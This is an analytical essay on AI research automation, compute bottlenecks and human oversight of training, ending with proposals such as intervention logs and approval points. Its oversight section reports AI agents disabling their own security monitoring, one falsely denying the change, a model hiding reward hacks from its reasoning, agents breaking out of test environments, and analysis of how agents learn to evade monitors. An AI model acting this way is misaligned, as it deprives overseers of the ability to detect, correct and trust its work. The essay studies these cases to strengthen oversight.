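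Experiments also need computing, and the supply of chips may not keep up with a growing number of AI researchers. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far extra labor can make up for a shortage of computing. Plentiful labor can largely replace scarce computing when σ is above 1, but extra labor achieves nothing when σ is 0, because each piece of research then needs fixed amounts of both.

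The difference is enormous when labor grows as much as the forecasts assume. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labor. If labor and computing have equal weight at first, and the amount of computing stays fixed, the total research input grows by these factors:

| σ | Growth in research input |
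|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 300 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

At σ = 0.5, the calculation is the same as the bottleneck formula with p = 0.5. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, or how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies respond by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can replace researchers.

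The estimate of σ depended on the measure of computing. It was 2.58 for the total amount of computing and −0.10 for the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was not statistically different from 0. Although each unit of computing had become cheaper, these large experiments had become more expensive because the models had grown so much.

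Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires discoveries to get so much easier as algorithms improve that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

Neither estimate is reliable. The study has only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

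Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argued in 2025 that computing power would remain a limit. *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, contrasts AI research with AlphaGo's task, where the game was the program's entire environment and the result was easy to check. He says researchers often find improvements by looking through data and following hunches, then commit a large training run to the result. He doubts that companies would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power to do research, and calls current progress "too correlated with increased compute" for a self-sustaining loop.

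Eth and Davidson have several replies to this kind of objection. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Plentiful labor can also save computing by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping runs once their results are clear. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing they would progress only 40% more slowly.

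The earlier cases support parts of both arguments. Khatri's team and Anthropic's researchers both found that methods that looked promising in small experiments could disappoint at larger scale, so some discoveries need large experiments. But the first half of Khatri's largest run was enough to predict the rest, and careful labor can prevent waste like much of the computing that OpenAI lost to failed surgeries and bugs. Extra labor can probably substitute for some experiments but not others, so neither a σ of 2.58 nor a σ of 0 is likely to be a good guide.

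### What Anthropic's figures measure

Companies have begun to report how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. In an October 2026 securities filing described by the news site Infobae, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

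Code output can rise 45-fold while research speeds up much less. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has modeled what Anthropic's code output implies. He points out that faster coding can raise useful output only to a limited extent if other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time, and that every result needs as much code and as much other work as before. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as many results, with twice as much code. A 45-fold rise must therefore include a lot of code that people would not previously have thought worth writing. Some of this code is useful, such as extra tests and experiments, but it probably adds less per line.

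Faster employees do not speed up progress in proportion either. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that employees would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. A model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests about eight times, and an estimate by Anthropic implies about 40. In the bottleneck formula, these correspond to values of p of 63%, 57% and 51%, so a modest disagreement about how much research time depends on employees' speed can produce very different estimates.

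METR (2026) reviewed an employee survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and concluded that it was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

The best measurement so far is of how quickly the models improve. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training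 computation did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

If progress is twice as fast as before and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then on a simple reading the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The bottleneck formula gives the same factor if 41% of research time became 45 times as fast. This is only an illustration, but it shows how code output can rise hugely while the pace of research rises much less.

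The pace of AI progress has also roughly doubled before, with little contribution from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and more RL, methods that people developed. METR's comparison period begins at about that time, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one, but the cause of the recent doubling is harder to establish than its size.

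Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report called a factor above 2 plausible. Anthropic has therefore disclosed only part of the labor that people and Claude do in its research loop.

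Even so, the measurements count against Lambert's expectation of no obvious acceleration. His warning that companies train their models toward popular tests still applies, because METR's estimate relies on benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s schedule and says that a naive extrapolation gives less than a year until AI can fully improve itself. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the bottleneck formula also allows a factor of two when only half of the work speeds up, so we can't tell from that figure whether the other half will follow.

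### Observations that would separate the views

The most informative thing to watch is how the pace changes as AI takes over more of the work. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1.3 when that share is 26%, 3.6 when it is 80% and 6.9 when it is 95%. If Claude came to lead 80% of Anthropic's research and progress stayed at twice the old rate, something other than human labor would be the limit. (The share of projects that Claude leads is not quite the share of time in the formula, so the comparison would be rough.)

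A shortage of chips would test the argument about computing. If a company's supply stopped growing while its AI researchers kept improving, Lambert would expect progress to slow, while Eth and Davidson would expect it to continue, and to accelerate if r is above 1. Companies could also publish how often improvements found in small experiments hold up in large models. A high success rate would mean labor can replace much of the computing.

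Repeating the Dota 2 project with agents would test judgment more directly. The organizers could give the agents a new game that nobody has written about, along with the algorithms and computing power that OpenAI's team had in June 2018. They would record every discarded run and every human decision, which OpenAI did not do, and then train a new program from scratch with the agents' final recipe. The agents' speed would have helped little if they discarded as many weeks of training as the people did. If they found the recipe in a few small experiments, the estimate of 1.6 for what automation can save would be far too low.

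## What this implies for human oversight

Automating the research loop would save time, but it would also change who notices problems. In the earlier cases, engineers tuned and restarted runs to make their systems stronger, and nobody listed this work as a safeguard. But they had to look at a run to fix it, and that was how they found bugs, strange behavior and rewards that a program was gaming. If agents fix the runs instead, people will stop looking at them unless someone gives them another reason to.

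### Supervision as a by-product

Staff at OpenAI and DeepSeek found problems in their systems without carrying out safety inspections. OpenAI's engineers discovered the problem with the Divine Rapier while tracking Rerun's rating, and the 128 leftover weights while debugging a failed surgery. DeepSeek's researchers had seen models exploit the neural networks that judged them, so they used such judges only briefly.

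The slowness of human work also helped oversight, because each surgery on OpenAI Five gave someone a chance to ask whether the run was still worth continuing. An agent can change and restart a run overnight without anyone asking that question.

This kind of supervision can miss reward gaming. Engineers look hardest at runs that are going badly, so they tend to find faults that lower the score, whereas gaming raises it. Anthropic's staff discovered that some of their automated researchers were gaming the tests only by examining how the agents had reached their high scores.

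### A penalty in the wrong place

A mistake at Google made a warning sign fade while the underlying problem grew. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a language model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

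The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with reward hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

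If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by its hacking-related terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

An engineer watching that measure could have been misled as easily as a program. Google's researchers could see the problem because they also measured the solutions themselves. In a similar run where the scoring system no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google does not penalize what models write in their reasoning, but the accident happened because the training code did something unintended, so somebody has to check the code as well as the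 policy.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The same month, OpenAI reported two cases in which coding agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), during a repair, one agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the workplace chat. Another removed a program's monitoring to make the program match an existing version, then falsely told the user it had not.

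Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that their instructions allowed the change. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

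A human programmer can also accidentally leave out a monitor when copying code, but would probably ask a colleague if unsure whether a security alert counted as a "message". The agents settled the question themselves, so telling agents to ask when they are unsure may not be enough. The false denial matters particularly for reviewers, who may get a wrong answer if they only ask an agent what it changed.

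### Why automated monitors can still watch more

People cannot review everything that agents now do. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitor that reviews tens of millions of interactions by the coding agents OpenAI uses internally. At five minutes each, ten million interactions would take a person about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 working years.

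Monitors can also work during training. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, describes one that OpenAI researchers tested while training an advanced reasoning model. They gave GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, simple instructions to look for reward hacking in coding tasks, and found it very effective. It did much better when it could read the trained model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results.

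People miss a great deal, as the level-25 bug in OpenAI Five and the labeling bugs in AutoGo showed. In the most serious recent example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, and that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

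So automated monitors clearly win on coverage. Whether they can replace engineers depends on whether the two catch the same faults. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faults and engineers catch 30%. If they miss faults independently, only

0.2 × 0.7 = 14%

escape both. Without the engineers, 20% escape, which is over 40% more. But if the engineers find only faults that the monitor also finds, removing them costs nothing. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap for engineers who train RL systems.

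There are reasons to expect monitors to share some failures with the systems they watch. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Breaking a rule pays on average if

gain from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

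If an agent gains 0.3 by breaking a rule and is penalized 1 when caught, obeying is better as long as the monitor detects more than 30% of violations. If the monitor detects 40% at first, but the agent learns to hide violations and the rate falls to 20%, breaking the rule gives the higher expected reward. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. A better monitor helps for a while, but Baum expects a repeated cycle of better monitoring and better evasion.

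This is a theoretical argument, and it applies most directly to monitors whose verdicts affect the reward. A company can keep other monitors out of training, so that the agent gets no practice in evading them. Even that may not be enough for monitors that read the agent's reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over what its written reasoning showed than any current model has, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist.

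### Where people should still decide

The cases suggest keeping people at a few points where their judgment mattered most and leaving routine tuning to agents.

| Point in the project | What happened in the cases | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a reward, grader or monitor | Google misapplied a penalty; agents removed monitors | a person approves the change first |
| Changing a learning rate or search setting | people and programs both did this well and badly | agents decide, and a program records it |
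| Continuing a long run | OpenAI stopped, went back and restarted | people review a saved copy at fixed points |
| Accepting a surprising result | outside teams rebuilt AlphaGo Zero and tested AlphaChip | a separate team repeats the work |

Approving changes to rewards need not take much time, since some teams, like OpenAI's on Dota 2, hardly change them after the start. Language model developers change graders more often because they keep adding tasks, so a company might approve each type of grader and then inspect a sample. The agent's account should not have permission to change rewards or graders without approval. If a written instruction were the only safeguard, the agent would have to interpret it, as happened at OpenAI.

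Routine settings are not always easy to tell from sensitive ones. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers, which looks like ordinary tuning but gave the model room to reason for much longer. A company could require approval for any setting that changes what a model can do or what its monitors can see.

OpenAI has already used a stopping point, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It halted access to an internal model, studied the model's failures, added new tests and rebuilt parts of its monitoring, then restored access with restrictions. The model had done good research, devising a better schedule for lowering the learning rate in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. But OpenAI had told it to report the results only in the company's chat, and it followed the contest's public instructions instead. A program that scored only the training result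 would have counted this as a success.

Reviews of a long run can add little delay if training continues in the meantime. AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days. Stopping it every week for a two-day review would have added 12 days, or 27%. If people had instead reviewed a saved copy while the league kept running, they would have lost time only when a review failed, and then only two days of training. This works when the danger lies in using the finished system, but a full stop is safer if the model might cause harm during training.

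Independent replication can reveal problems that reviewers cannot find by reading code. Rerun, for example, exposed the problem with the Divine Rapier that was hidden in the original run. The team repeating the work should use new random seeds and, if possible, different agents, since two copies of one model may make the same mistake. The AlphaChip dispute showed that a failed replication can be hard to interpret unless the original team supplies its full procedure.

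Reviewers' time is the scarcest resource. If carefully checking one Anthropic engineer's daily code took 20 minutes in 2024, the 45-fold rise in output since then means it would now take 15 hours. No company can require such careful review of every change, which is the main argument for a short list of decisions that people must approve. Managers also need to limit how many of these decisions reach each reviewer in a day, and accept that work will sometimes wait.

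### An intervention log

OpenAI Five's table of changes is a good starting point for recording such decisions, because it lets outsiders see when people altered the run. But it leaves out reverted surgeries, and it does not state who made each decision or why. A fuller log could look like this, with examples from OpenAI's own projects:

| Date | Change | Reason | Who or what decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
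| August 18, 2018 | one courier per team | fans said the old rule was not the real game | Dota 2 team | kept |
| August 2018 | repeated changes to the learning rate | hope of a sudden improvement before a tournament | team members, by hand | lost both games; team advised against the practice |
| not published | network controls buyback in every game at once | to replace a script | Dota 2 team | play got worse; gradual introduction worked |
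| spring 2019 | return to a version with scripted inventory | unstable training | Dota 2 team | used against OG |
| October 3, 2026 | alerts to security team disabled | instruction not to send messages | coding agent | OpenAI reported an incident |

The log should record the reason for each change before anyone knows the outcome, since people easily find better reasons afterwards. In recording who decided, it should distinguish changes an agent made alone from those a named person approved. For approved changes, it could also record how long the reviewer spent.

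A program should create the log entries from the actual changes to code and settings, and store them where the agents cannot edit them. Agents can add explanations but should not keep the log, because the agent that falsely denied removing a monitor could also have left the removal out. Jang's log for AutoGo shows that automatic records are practical, though an intervention log would also have to cover what people did.

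*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information about their agents and give it to investigators on request after an incident. An intervention log would show investigators whether a monitor had changed before the incident and who had allowed the change. A company could also use the log to count how often agents decide alone and how often people reverse their decisions.

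### Instruments that already exist

Several existing instruments provide part of this oversight. Reproducibility checklists, like the one Pineau proposed, make a finished result easier to check. But researchers fill them in when they submit a paper, which is too late to stop a training run, and they can complete them without mentioning reverted changes or who made those changes.

Company safety frameworks set thresholds for how far AI may speed up or automate research before the company must add safeguards. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google concludes that its AI research has not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Both findings could be true even if engineers used to catch mistakes in a component that is now automated. Thresholds also depend on the people who apply them. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands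 AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

Measures of research automation, such as Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads, show how much work has moved to AI. They would be more useful for oversight if companies also published how many changes to rewards and monitors people approved, and how long each approval typically took.

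Embedded evaluators can examine work in progress. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR and three other organizations, each with an agreed scope. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A few evaluators cannot replace the everyday attention of hundreds of engineers, but with an intervention log they could at least choose which changes to examine.

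Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself without people, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

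METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 77 days. A 60-day wait would have ended before the study did, and a 90-day wait would have left 13 days to act on it. Evaluators might work faster on a single model, but 60 days still seems tight. The wait also causes a larger proportional delay as research speeds up. It would add 16–25% to the development time of a generation that takes a year, and 50–75% to one that takes four months, assuming the company could do nothing useful in the meantime.

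| Instrument | When it applies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility checklist | after the research | discarded runs and who made decisions |
| AI research threshold | when a company assesses a model | checks lost before the model crosses it |
| Automation metric | at intervals | whether people examined the work |
| Embedded evaluators | during the research | most daily changes, and redacted evidence in public |
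| Amodei's wait | before a stronger model joins the research | problems in the run that produced the model |
| Intervention log | at each change | problems that nobody changed anything to fix |

### Cost, secrecy and rubber-stamping

Companies competing to release models have an obvious reason to skip reviews. If each of OpenAI Five's roughly 20 surgeries had needed an extra day for approval, the ten-month run would have taken about 7% longer. That delay seems acceptable, but a company that makes changes every hour would face a much longer one unless it limited approval to sensitive changes. Reviews could also save time. The OpenAI Five team threw away a lot of training after bad changes, some of which a reviewer might have prevented.

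A voluntary rule is weakest when a competitor is close behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei's later plan for legislation partly addresses these concerns, since a law would also bind competitors, but a company that helps write the rules can still shape them to suit itself.

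Secrecy is a harder problem for the log. Its entries would reveal training methods that competitors want, and a list of weaknesses in monitors could help someone evade those monitors. Companies could give embedded evaluators the full log, publish only counts at first, and release older entries once the methods are out of date. OpenAI published its Dota 2 table after the project ended. The public would still have to trust the evaluators about recent work, and the heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic suggest that the public might see very little.

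Reviewers can also approve everything without reading it. A high approval rate does not prove this, because most of the changes may be good. A company could test for it by slipping deliberately faulty changes into the queue, in a copy of the system where they can do no harm. If reviewers caught only 5 out of 20, their approval would be weak evidence that a change was good, and the company would need to give them more time or fewer cases. Reviewers should not rely mainly on summaries written by the agent that made the change.

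The law can encourage or discourage empty approvals. Amodei proposes that complying with new AI rules should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and thinks liability alone is not enough. Under such a rule, a log full of ten-second approvals would be evidence against the company that kept it. Managers would then have a reason to give reviewers enough time, but companies would also have a reason to record less, so the law would have to require the log as well.
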